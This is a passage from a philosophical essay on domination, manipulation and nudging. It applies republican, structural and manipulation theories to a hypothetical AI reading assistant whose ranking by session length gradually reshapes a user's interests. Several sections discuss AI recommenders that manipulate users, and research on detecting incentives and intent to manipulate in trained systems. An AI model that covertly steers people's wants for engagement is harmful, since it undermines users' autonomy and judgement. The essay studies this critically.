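The grocer serves the regime without meaning to. A journalist may serve a feed in a similar way when she learns that angry headlines spread further there and starts writing them. She only wants readers, but she helps teach them to expect news to sound angry.

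But the grocer is a poor example of power over what people want. Havel says that if the grocer took the sign down, he would lose his position and some of his pay, and his children might lose their chance of higher education. An unspoken threat makes him comply, but his wants stay much the same. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and caste, argued that subordinate people often act out consent in public and voice their dissent elsewhere. Sharon Krause's mother, who insisted on ladylike steps, is a better example if she believed in the standard she was enforcing.

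In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), Langdon Winner argued that objects can embody political arrangements. His most famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island that the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on them. Later scholars have disputed that story. Winner's example of the tomato harvester is more useful here because he found no plot to get rid of small farms. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that was profitable only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

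Winner thought that other technologies practically require a particular kind of politics. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command.

A ranking target resembles the harvester. Once engineers have written "maximise session length" into the assistant, the software selects what readers see every evening, and nobody has to reconsider what deserves their attention. But Winner's examples mostly concern what people can do, whereas the assistant also affects what they want. His examples also leave open whether the artefact itself dominates anyone, because even if the bridge story were true, we could say that Moses dominated people by means of the bridges.

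### Whether domination needs a dominator

Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, imagines a society that treats both rape and a woman's "no" as part of flirting. The law may forbid rape, but courts hardly ever convict. Men there have power over women because of how everyone else behaves, whether or not the men want that power. Gädeke calls these other people, who may be men or women, peripheral agents. They do not themselves dominate a particular woman, but they keep up the norms that make her vulnerable.

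Next she imagines a woman in this society who works at a women's helpdesk, lives in a women's housing project and avoids men entirely. No particular man is in a position to interfere with her. But advertisements and remarks in the street still treat her sexuality as something for men to interpret, and she has no say in this. Gädeke calls the woman's situation systemic domination. Coffee (2015), in *Two Spheres of Domination*, similarly holds that freedom includes being able to help reshape a society's background norms.

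Hasan (2021) argues in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies that individuals as such ever dominate.

Pettit and Lovett reply that to be dominated is to have a master. Structures matter because they give some people power over others, but they only make domination possible. On this view, the woman who avoids men is only at risk of domination. Lovett imagines an island where a few masters own many slaves, until the masters repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may still be hungry, but Lovett says nobody dominates them any longer.

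The island case is convincing partly because everyone who enforced slavery has left, whereas the people who keep up the norms in Gädeke's society are still there. A case from the nineteenth-century American labour movement is harder for Pettit and Lovett. A worker with no land or tools has not yet taken a job but will have to take one from somebody. She seems to have lost some freedom already, although no particular employer has power over her yet. Calling this a mere risk understates the problem, since she cannot avoid having a boss.

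On the agent-based view, a complaint of domination is made against someone who could have acted differently, and Gädeke tries to preserve this feature. She denies that a system has any power beyond that of the people acting within it, so she is closer to Pettit than Hasan is. In *Who Should Fight Domination?* she argues that dominators, dominated people and peripheral agents share a political responsibility to change the structure. This responsibility is separate from moral blame for what any of them did.

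Both sides could condemn the same norms. Their disagreement matters most when removing the powerful party would leave everyone else's situation largely unchanged.

### Who dominates when the system is an AI?

Hoeksema thinks the main republican question about general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT is who controls it. Suppose one company develops a model and another uses it to build the reading assistant. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, and the second company can change the ranking target at any time. On the agent-based view, either company could dominate the reader through whatever it can knowingly change without her having any check on it. The company running the assistant has more direct power over her.

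The person in charge of software is sometimes easy to identify. Hoeksema describes how Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and asked users that December whether he should step down as its head. Of more than 17 million votes, 57.5% were in favor. He stepped down as chief executive the following May but still owned the platform, so the users had influenced him only because he let them.

The claim that nobody dominates is more plausible when everyone involved has little room to act differently. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that market forces dominate in this way. A producer who makes what she thinks best instead of what pays goes out of business. If any assistant that stopped maximising session length lost its readers to one that carried on, the company's managers would have little choice about the ranking. Hasan could then hold that market institutions dominate the reader.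 Pettit could reply that the state can regulate every company at once and has failed to.

On the agent-based view, a firm that runs its warehouse with an "algo-boss" can still hold the power if it can change or switch off the software, even though there may seem to be no dominator here either. The software sets workloads and cuts the hours of workers who miss its targets, or dismisses them, and they typically cannot contest this.

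For an AI system to dominate in its own right on the republican account, several things would have to be true of it:

- It would have to be an agent, able to act intentionally on something like beliefs and desires. Pettit accepts that organised groups can be agents, so an agent need not be a single human being.
- It would need the power to interfere in people's choices at will, so that what it did depended on its own aims and not just on an operator's instructions.
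- It would have to be aware of that power.
- The people subject to it would have to lack suitable control over it, whether directly or through institutions they control.

A developer's ability to shut down an AI system would not by itself prevent the system from dominating its users. A plantation overseer can dominate the people he supervises even though the owner could dismiss him, because they cannot dismiss him themselves. A model that only scores articles for a feed would hardly count as an agent. An AI system that plans long tasks, predicts how its users will react and chooses its own means comes closer to being one, though philosophers dispute whether such systems have beliefs or desires.

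On Hasan's view, domination does not require a will. If people treated an AI system's outputs as authoritative, the system could be part of a dominating institution, but it would not dominate in its own right any more than a statute does. Gädeke treats status as a social practice between humans, and sets aside the possibility of a deity or alien so powerful that it needed nobody's support. An AI system that could run and defend itself without human help would resemble that alien. Any other AI system's power would depend partly on the people who install it, maintain it and defer to it, much as a man's power in Gädeke's example of a sexist society depends on peripheral agents.

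### The objection about real interests

If power has worked against the interests of someone who is content, her interests must differ from what she says she wants. Social Theory Applied reports the common criticism that Lukes defines interests as what people would want if they were not under the power in question. The observer then seems to decide what they really want. Anyone with a political theory could dismiss other people's stated wishes this way, and a government could use the same reasoning to coerce people for their own good. The theory also becomes hard to test if both contentment and protest count as evidence of power.

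In 1974, Lukes replied that a person's real interests are what she would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, independently of the other party's power, for instance through democratic participation. Neither the powerful nor the theorist should decide them for her. We can look for evidence in what people do when that power weakens. Lukes pointed to low-caste Hindus who converted to more egalitarian religions when they had the chance, which suggested that they had not freely accepted their place. He also thought it obvious that informed people in Gary would prefer not to be poisoned, provided that cleaner air would not lead to job losses.

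He conceded more in the book's second edition, three decades later. He accepted that people have many interests, which can conflict, and that what counts as a "real" one depends on a framework the investigator has to defend. He also described false consciousness as the result of a power to mislead, and denied that identifying it requires privileged access to the truth.

This largely answers the charge of authoritarianism, because showing that somebody has misled a person gives nobody permission to coerce her. It answers the problem of evidence less well. The low-caste converts may have wanted to escape all along, as Scott would suspect, in which case the caste system had controlled their behaviour without shaping their wants. And if a power has reshaped someone's wants, those wants may not change back when it weakens, so the evidence Lukes looks for is least likely to appear in the cases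 that worry him most.

In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter distinguishes people's mistakes about what is good for them in itself from their mistakes about how to get what they want. The second kind is easier to prove. If the woman with the assistant still wants good local schools but has missed the news that the council is cutting their budget, we can show her the mistake by appealing to her own aims. If she no longer cares about the schools, we have to argue that she ought to.

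Refusing to make such arguments also causes a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an account based only on what people actually value cannot identify domination when propaganda has shaped a person's values thoroughly enough. Pettit largely avoids this problem by asking who controls the power, but he gives up on saying whether the change in the person's wants was itself a wrong.

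### The structural verdict on the reading assistant

Lukes would ask whether the woman would have lost interest in local politics without the ranking's influence. If not, the company exercised power over her even though she never complained and nobody there intended the change. It benefited from her longer sessions, and she became less likely to notice or contest decisions that affect her.

Thompson's charge needs more evidence than a change in taste. The user must also have come to accept the company's power as legitimate, perhaps by thinking that an evening list naturally ought to hold her attention. The company or others like it must have encouraged that belief for their own benefit. Gädeke's verdict would still depend on whether users count as having lower social standing.

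The direction of the change matters more to structural theorists than to republicans. Lukes would have much less reason to object if the assistant had steered the reader towards the school budget, but steering her towards gardening would raise much the same worry as celebrity news if it also crowded out politics. The two views also differ on the remedy, because a structural theorist would expect her to use any control over the ranking to ask for more celebrity news.

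## The view that what matters is how an influence works on a person's reasoning

Philosophers who write about manipulation look first at how the reading assistant changed the reader's mind, whereas republicans look at the power its owner holds, and structural theorists at where her wants came from and whom they serve. If the assistant had convinced her to read about celebrities by giving her good reasons, these philosophers would see little to object to, however powerful the company was. They might object if it changed her mind in some other way, even if she could easily stop using it, and even if the change did her good.

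Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts" decision-making does not explain what that involves. One suggestion is that the manipulator bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition is too narrow, because exaggeration and guilt trips leave the target able to deliberate. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, as the example of the job candidate who dresses up for an interview showed. Philosophers have therefore looked for a more specific account.

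### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential account in 2019, with digital technology in mind. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person affected isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. For example, a surgeon might tell a patient that 90% of patients survive an operation, knowing that fewer would agree to it if he said that 10% die. The patient hears the number but doesn't notice how the wording affects her decision. The account also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both work in the open.

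Nagging is the hardest case for the view that manipulation has to be hidden. A teenager who asks for a phone every evening hides neither what he is doing nor why. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not the teenager, whose intention is obvious.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes an online case of the same kind. Zaire works in online marketing and does not plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, and she does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she still begins to doubt her plans.

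Klenk also has an argument that does not rely on intuitions about such cases. If manipulation must stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride manipulates her only if she fails to notice, which depends on her alertness or on luck. Victims who could have seen through the trick would seem partly to blame, and governments would have a reason to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Defenders of the hiddenness requirement could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough. But Susser and his co-authors reject this weaker version, and it would not cover nagging, which is done openly.

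### Trickery and pressure

Other philosophers treat manipulation as a wider family of tricks that includes deception. A manipulator may induce a false belief, as a liar does, but may also induce a misplaced emotion or draw attention to the wrong thing. Iago does all three when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle proposed ideals for these mental states: beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. The ideal for attention is useful for judging feeds, because a ranking can direct attention without containing any claims.

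Capasso's point that true statements can mislead applies to these accounts too. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes.

Supporters of trickery accounts disagree about which standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. Klenk discusses a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely believes that she ought to feel this guilty. He has tricked her into a faulty emotion if the standard is objective and her guilt is excessive by it, but not if the standard is his own.

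Peer pressure is a harder problem for these accounts because it need not involve a trick. Teenagers who tell a friend that he will be left out unless he smokes may be telling him the truth.

Some philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. This account handles peer pressure and nagging well, but it leaves out Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept that manipulation can take other forms.

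Joel Rudinow proposed that a manipulator either deceives his target or plays on a supposed weakness. This fits more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two methods have in common.

### Mistakes, reasons and carelessness

Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, tries to answer that question in a 2025 book. He argues that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. The boy who smokes, for example, thinks it would be better to refuse but gives in to his fear of being left out.

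The claim about akrasia is the weak point, and Noggle grants in his entry that it may not convince everyone. Suppose a mother decides that another month of her son's nagging would be worse for her than buying the phone, so she buys it. Her decision seems sensible under the circumstances, yet many people would still say that her son manipulated her.

Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Suppose a man gets his friend to see a doctor about a lump by telling him, falsely, that the receptionist fancies him. The friend has good reason to go, but he goes because of the receptionist rather than the lump. Renzo stresses that manipulators use their victims' reasoning rather than switching it off. Iago's plan, for example,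 required Othello to conclude from a handkerchief that Desdemona was unfaithful.

The difficulty is deciding which reasons count. A person may have reasons based on what she enjoys, on what would be good for her, and on what she owes to others. The reading assistant might have helped its user respond to the first kind while drawing her away from the third.

Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. On his account, someone manipulates another person when he aims to get her to do, think or feel something and does not care whether his method will show her any reasons she has for it. Klenk applies this to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help people see why they might want to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase use of the app and would have sent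 them whether or not they helped in this way.

This covers Iago, the nagging teenager and the advertisements that Zaire saw. It also covers most sellers, and a parent who distracts a crying toddler with a biscuit, because they are not trying to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions are manipulative on his account, and that coercion may be a form of manipulation. He can accept this because he does not think manipulation is bad by definition. The drawback is that calling something manipulative no longer implies that anything is wrong with it.

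Shlomo Cohen goes further in his 2025 book and denies that manipulation has a sharp boundary. He lists features that make it more natural to think of someone as operating another person like a machine, such as getting into her head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, concealing what one is doing and affecting her in ways she does not want. None of these features is necessary, and many come in degrees. Cohen also denies that manipulation is even typically bad. On his view, a host who uses a little flattery to put a nervous guest at ease is manipulating her, and social life would be much harder without this kind of manipulation. He thinks manipulation has a bad name because people think of the most extreme examples.

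The obvious objection to Cohen's broad use of "manipulative" is that it drops the criticism the word usually implies. But he may be right that no definition will fit every case. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics we often don't need one. We can identify the feature that prompted the complaint, such as an app's use of people's loneliness, and ask whether that sort of influence is objectionable.

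### Why manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb by playing on a terrorist's emotions, most people would want him to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is plausibly a presumption against manipulation, which some situations remove and others outweigh. A footballer who feints does nothing wrong, because the presumption doesn't apply to him. It does apply to the interrogator, and although his reason to manipulate is strong enough to outweigh it, it would still be better if he could find the bomb another way.

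Harm cannot fully explain why manipulation is objectionable, because manipulation that benefits its target can still seem objectionable. The more common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own choices.

Suppose Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away, perhaps by exaggerating how disappointed her friends would be. He seems to have supported her autonomy, since he helped her keep her own resolution. Most of us would probably think he did the right thing overall. Yet it also seems that he should have used an honest method if one would have worked, and this is hard to account for with the autonomy explanation.

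A defender could deny that Irving did anything even slightly wrong. A better reply is that he briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy to protect it in the long run, and that the brief loss still counts against him. But if the loss counts even though Tonya ends up with more autonomy than she would otherwise have had, the objection seems to be to how Irving treated her, not to how much autonomy he left her with.

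Kantian accounts start from how the manipulator treats the other person. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators see reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason if it works better than a good one. Renzo argues that a manipulator uses someone's own reasoning for his ends, and he extends this to manipulation for the target's benefit. In Tonya's case, Irving has made it his aim that she keep her resolution, and he does not leave her free to decide whether to pursue it. This explains why an honest conversation would have been better. Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. That explanation fits the case less well, since Irving may have saved her from a much worse mistake.

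Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She points out that people who are manipulated still make their own choices, and that courtship often involves manipulation that both sides welcome. Her critics reply that false beliefs can stop people from achieving aims they chose for themselves, which is a kind of loss of autonomy. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some right other than a right not to be manipulated. She then has to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and it has to be one we already had reason to believe in.

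### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most of these accounts describe influence by someone who is trying to achieve something, but perhaps nobody was trying to change what the reading assistant's user cared about.

Some philosophers require little intention even when the manipulator is human. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something while being reckless about the means, and need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty, though she never consciously intends this. But Joan still has motives, whereas a ranking program may have none.

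Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson try to explain manipulation without appealing to intentions in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They give an example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm learns that showing far-right propaganda alongside advertisements for guns gets the most viewing time and clicks. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but cannot look away. The engineer expected none of this, so it would be odd to say that she manipulated anyone, yet it is tempting to say that somebody or something did.

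One solution is to define manipulation entirely by its effect on the target, for example as influence that makes her beliefs, desires or emotions worse than they should be. Pepp and colleagues show that this definition is too broad, because it includes influences that don't manipulate anyone. For example, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one, so the mud gives her a false belief and makes her anxious. Daniel has left a relationship that was built on heavy drinking, and when he sees a stranger in a shop who looks like his former partner, he suddenly wants to buy alcohol.

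They therefore add that a feature or behaviour manipulates people only if it exists or occurs partly because it tends to influence them in this way. Jane's fear of cracks is not why the mud looks like one, and the effect on Daniel is not why the stranger's face looks as it does. But the Instagram algorithm shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching. Joan's presents probably meet the condition too, since she gives them partly because they make people feel guilty.

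The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it needs a separate account of what makes an influence bad. It also broadens the idea of manipulation considerably. Even an object such as a chain letter would seem to qualify, if people keep copying it because it threatens them with bad luck. The philosophers themselves are open to the idea that advertising as an institution can manipulate.

They also consider treating talk of manipulative machines as a useful figure of speech, but they lean towards choosing whichever concept would serve us best, even if it departs somewhat from ordinary usage. To prevent harmful influence, it makes more sense to look for things that keep producing the influence because it works than for streaks of mud, which affect one person once. We can do this without proving what anyone was thinking. In the Cardiff University article, they conclude that companies should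 take precautions before releasing such algorithms.

Klenk applies his idea of careless, or indifferent, influence to machines. A program that selects whatever gets clicks does so regardless of whether it shows anyone a reason. In 2021 he suggested that machines may even be unable to influence people in any other way, since most AI systems could not grasp what causes what, let alone what counts as a reason for something. This is less obvious for an assistant that can explain its suggestions and revise them when a user objects. But such an assistant would still be careless in Klenk's sense if it gave good reasons only because they keep people talking.

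His definition still requires the manipulator to have an aim, which leaves open whether software can have one. The definition is easier to apply to the system's designers, who can be careless about how the system influences users even if they never foresaw the result.

In his own chapter of the book, Klenk separates the act of manipulating from what happens to the person being manipulated. On this account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the capacities of the person or thing responsible. Othello, for example, would have the same complaint if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. The account requires a theory of which influences are unjust, and that theory would have to cover software that nobody designed to be unfair.

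### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Engineers who want to detect manipulation need a definition they can test. Carroll and colleagues sort the possible definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do this to show where the definitions differ, and do not propose one of their own.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the person's behaviour or state of mind. If a recommender is rewarded for everything a user watches over several months, for example, it can gain by changing what the user will want to watch later. It would gain nothing from this if it were rewarded only for the next click. But a system may never learn to act on such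 an incentive, and it may also manipulate people without one, for example by copying manipulative writing from its training data.

They say a system has intent if it acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will further some objective, whether or not it has a mind. One possible test is to change how people respond to the system and see whether it adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence over them. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. Without an intent requirement, a system that does something manipulative once while trying actions at random would count as a manipulator.

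Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and that someone who knows and does not agree is being coerced. But nagging seems to fit neither description. A mother whose son nags her knows what he is doing and doesn't agree to it, but he isn't coercing her. It is also unclear what a person would have to be unaware of. She may know that an algorithm chose her reading list without knowing how its developers trained it or why it picked a particular story.

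Judging whether an influence harmed someone requires comparing them with how they would have been without it. For a feed, the alternative could be a list in date order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each gives a different answer. Counting every change as harmful would not work either, because a maths tutor has to change what its students believe to be of any use.

The proposal dates from 2023, and philosophers still have not agreed on which of its four elements are necessary. Noggle's 2025 account does not require covertness, because people can make mistakes under open pressure. Cohen's list of features overlaps with intent, covertness and harm, but he treats his features as considerations that make an influence more or less manipulative. Noggle's encyclopedia entry, revised in March 2026, still lists several competing answers to whether algorithms can manipulate.

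### What the accounts imply about the reading assistant

Suppose the company explains above every list that it ranks stories by how long they are likely to keep people reading. The woman understands this from the first day, but over two years she still loses her interest in local politics.

On the hidden-influence account, the company probably did not manipulate her, because she knew how the ranking worked. On Klenk's account, the company did manipulate her, and telling her about the ranking did not make it any less careless. The company chose the ranking to lengthen her sessions and would have used it whether or not it showed her any reason to read about celebrities.

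On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether she made a mistake. If she only wanted something pleasant to read after work, it is hard to find one. But if she was also relying on the list to decide how to vote, she gave too much attention to things that had no bearing on that decision. We should be careful not to assume that anyone who swaps the school budget for celebrity news must have reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a warning from Sarah Skwire, who accused two economists of showing contempt for poorer people by treating choices they disapproved of as signs of manipulation.

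In a second version of the case, the company secretly puts council news at the top because its editors think those articles will show the woman why the budget matters to her. They rely on her habit of opening whatever comes first, and would drop the method if it stopped helping her see those reasons. The influence is hidden and exploits a weakness in how she makes decisions, so Susser and his co-authors would have grounds to call it manipulation. Klenk would not, because the editors care about showing her reasons. A rule requiring companies to disclose their rankings would address this version but not the first, and a rule against ranking by session length would address only the first.

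### When every step is open and the sum is one-sided

All these accounts are easiest to apply to a single act of influence. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a new school tax and ten against it. Each week, an assistant gives the woman one argument, with accurate sources, and tells her which side it supports. The assistant invites objections and corrects itself when she finds an error. After a year, she has heard all ten arguments against the tax but only two in favour, and she is firmly opposed.

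It is hard to find any manipulation in any single week. The assistant did not hide anything about the argument, pressure her or play on her emotions, and it took care to offer real reasons. She may not have made a mistake either, since opposing the tax was reasonable given what she had heard.

One reply is that the selection misled her, as the true stories about plane crashes misled the traveller. If she took the twelve arguments for a fair sample, she had a false belief. But suppose the assistant had told her at the start that, like a party newspaper, it would mostly present the case against the tax. She would have known that the selection was one-sided, but she still could not have fully corrected for this without knowing the eight missing arguments.

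A defender of the view could judge the whole year instead of each week. Renzo could object if someone had arranged the series so that she would respond badly to her reasons, but perhaps nobody did. We would also need some idea of what mix of arguments is fair. Equal numbers for each side will not always be right, since a fair mix need not include as many arguments for a flat Earth as for a round one.

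Most people accept one-sided newspapers, partly because readers can easily find others with opposing views. If the woman gets nearly all her arguments from one assistant, her strongest complaint may be that she had no say in which ones it left out.

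## The sceptical view that most technological influence is not domination

Most people don't think that the editor of a one-sided newspaper dominates its readers, and a sceptic would say much the same about the reading assistant. Sceptics can grant that the assistant changed the woman's interests, and even that the change was bad for her, but they deny that shaping someone amounts to dominating her. Some also doubt that technology shapes people as strongly as its critics think. Like those who object to "cheap domination", sceptics worry that the charge of domination will mean little if it applies to nearly everybody.

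### Foucault on power and domination

One source for this view is the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. In an interview in January 1984, a few months before his death, he distinguished power from domination, though many readers took him to mean that power is everywhere and nobody can escape it. *A minimum of domination* (Freyenhagen, 2026) reconstructs the distinction, mostly from that interview and others of the period.

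Foucault used "power" to mean any relation in which people try to determine how others behave. Such relations exist between parents and children and between lovers, and he thought no society could exist without them. Power requires that the other person keep some freedom, so a slave in chains is only under physical constraint. In a state of domination, the relation has become so fixed that the same side always controls the other, which has very little freedom to act.

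Foucault's main example of a state of domination is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could be unfaithful to her husband, get money out of him or refuse him sex. Foucault still called this a state of domination, because these were only tricks and never reversed the situation. A few successful acts of resistance therefore do not show that someone is free of domination.

Freyenhagen finds Foucault's texts inconclusive on whether he sharply distinguished power from domination. He thinks it is more coherent to read them as describing a continuum. At one end, people can easily resist each other and swap roles, and at the other they can do neither. A university teacher and her student are in between. She marks his essays, but he can contest a mark, complain formally or give her a bad review. Freyenhagen also points out that being able to leave a relation differs from being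 able to reverse it. Marriage is now much easier to leave than it was in the nineteenth century, though the roles within it often remain fairly fixed.

Foucault thought that modern societies contain many power relations, which sometimes reinforce and sometimes cancel one another. A teenager has more room to choose when his parents, friends and teachers want different things from him than when they all push him the same way.

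However, Foucault said that not everything is bad but everything is dangerous, because a power relation that people can still change can turn into domination. Freyenhagen adds that people can contribute to this by treating the relation as more fixed than it is. For example, a reader who assumes that the order in which her assistant presents the news is fixed will not look for a way to change it.

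Foucault and Pettit could agree about the kindly slaveholder, whose slaves cannot reverse their position however well he treats them. They would differ more over the reading assistant. Pettit would care most about whether the company's power is under suitable control. Foucault would also ask how easily the woman could resist the ranking and what else was influencing her.

### Verbeek on living with technological influence

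Foucault thought people could do more than submit to power or fight it. In *Technologies of the Self* (1988), he listed "technologies of power", which direct people's conduct, alongside "technologies of the self", by which people work on themselves. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek applied this part of Foucault's thought to physical devices in *Moralizing Technology* (2011).

Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus as something separate from the mother's body and lets doctors measure it against a norm. The fetus comes to look like a possible patient, and its parents become people who may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They can refuse the scan, but now that it exists, refusing it is also a decision they are responsible for. The scan has changed what it is like to be an expectant parent without forcing anyone to do anything.

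Verbeek concludes that there is no self untouched by technology to protect. Freedom therefore cannot be the absence of technological influence and has to lie in how people relate to it. They can find out how a device affects them, decide what they think of that, and change how they use it. For example, the woman with the assistant might read the council minutes before she opens her list, because she knows how the list affects her evenings.

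Verbeek's account of freedom is sensible for people who live among machines, but it helps the company less than it may seem to, because people can take a stance only on influences they notice. The assistant may have left its user less free by Verbeek's standard, because its influence was too gradual for her to respond to.

We also can't tell which kinds of shaping are acceptable just from the fact that all technologies shape their users. A well-known argument from behavioural economics is meant to go further.

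### Whether unavoidable influence is innocent

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge" in a 2008 book of that name. A nudge leaves every option open and hardly changes what any of them costs, yet it moves people in a predictable direction. In their main example, Carolyn runs the food services for a large school system and knows that pupils tend to take the food they see first. She could arrange the food at random, to maximise profits, or to give pupils what she thinks is best for them. Because she has to put something first, Thaler and Sunstein concluded that it makes no sense to object to the mere fact that she influences the pupils, and that she should choose the arrangement that makes them better off.

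Ivanković and Moles (2025) separate the parts of this argument. People's surroundings unavoidably influence their choices, but critics of nudging never denied that. Carolyn, the cafeteria manager, can avoid paternalism, for instance by arranging the food to maximise profit. She can also arrange it without thinking about how the arrangement affects people's choices, as most cafeteria managers presumably did before anyone wrote about nudges.

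The crowded subway train illustrates this gap. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse shoving a rival out of the door. Nor is a company excused for choosing the story that best suits its own purposes just because it has to put some story first. Hansen and Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that policy-makers take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in people's lives, so objections to nudging deserve an answer.

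Defenders of nudges often say that a nudge only replaces one influence with another of a similar kind. Thomas Douglas argues that if this makes nudges acceptable, then a neurochemical intervention that most of us would think wrong is acceptable too. Brain chemistry already influences our choices, so someone who secretly altered it could also claim to be replacing one influence with another.

Ivanković and Moles think they can rescue a narrower version of the argument. Suppose Carolyn, now the manager of a single cafeteria, can reliably predict what people will choose under every arrangement, including the one she inherited. If she leaves the food where it is, she still knows what they will eat and lets it happen. She cannot avoid controlling the outcome, so it hardly matters morally whether she moves the food. Her colleague Bill has just started learning how arrangements affect choices and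 can predict only one of these effects, so he can avoid this kind of control by not using what he knows.

They support this with a sequel. A customer organises a protest against Carolyn's methods, and she loses her job. The remaining staff know nothing about nudging and happen to put the food in almost the same order. Then James, who knows as much about nudging as Carolyn did, arrives and happily leaves the food where it is. If the customer had a complaint against Carolyn, he seems to have the same one against James.

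This is convincing, and the train case can be changed to match it. Suppose a passenger knows that, however he stands, he will push somebody out of the door. We could not blame him for pushing someone, but we could still ask why he picked his rival. The repaired argument excuses Carolyn for having control, but it leaves open how she should use it. Ivanković and Moles accept this, and say that their version does not favour any particular aim, including the pupils' welfare.

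The argument therefore only partly defends the company behind the reading assistant. If the company can predict the effects of every ranking, date order would be as much its choice as any other order, and critics could not demand that it stop influencing people. But it would still have to defend ranking by session length. It would also have admitted that it knowingly controls what its readers are likely to read, which is close to what republicans accuse it of. It could share this control by letting readers choose the order of their lists, just as Carolyn could ask the pupils how they want the food arranged.

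### Hypernudges

A cafeteria counter may also be a poor comparison. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) contrasts two ways of steering drivers. A speed hump slows everyone, including ambulance crews in an emergency, and stays the same whatever drivers do. Drivers can ignore Google Maps, but if one misses a suggested turn, it works out a new route from her position and the current traffic.

Yeung calls nudges of this second sort hypernudges. They adjust to what each person does and can also adjust to patterns across the whole population. They send data back to the company, which can store it and use it for other purposes. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

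These differences matter on Foucault's account because they affect how people can resist. Pupils who think the cafeteria is pushing chips on them can all point to the same counter, but readers with personalised lists have no shared arrangement and may not know that their lists differ. The assistant can also use resistance to adjust its suggestions. If the woman skips a story about one actor, it learns to try a different one.

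Still, constant updating is not objectionable in itself. When a driver ignores Google Maps' directions, it gives her a new route to the place she asked for, and most drivers are glad of it. The reading assistant also adapts, but to lengthen the woman's sessions, which she never asked for. So the worry depends largely on who sets the target. If she could tell the assistant to keep her well informed about the council, the same constant updating would help her.

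Some sceptics think that critics of technology regularly mistake facts about how a system works for evidence of its influence. Yeung, for example, describes hypernudges as extremely powerful because they are networked, pervasive and continuously updated, but a system can be continuously updated without changing anybody's mind.

### Doubts about advertising

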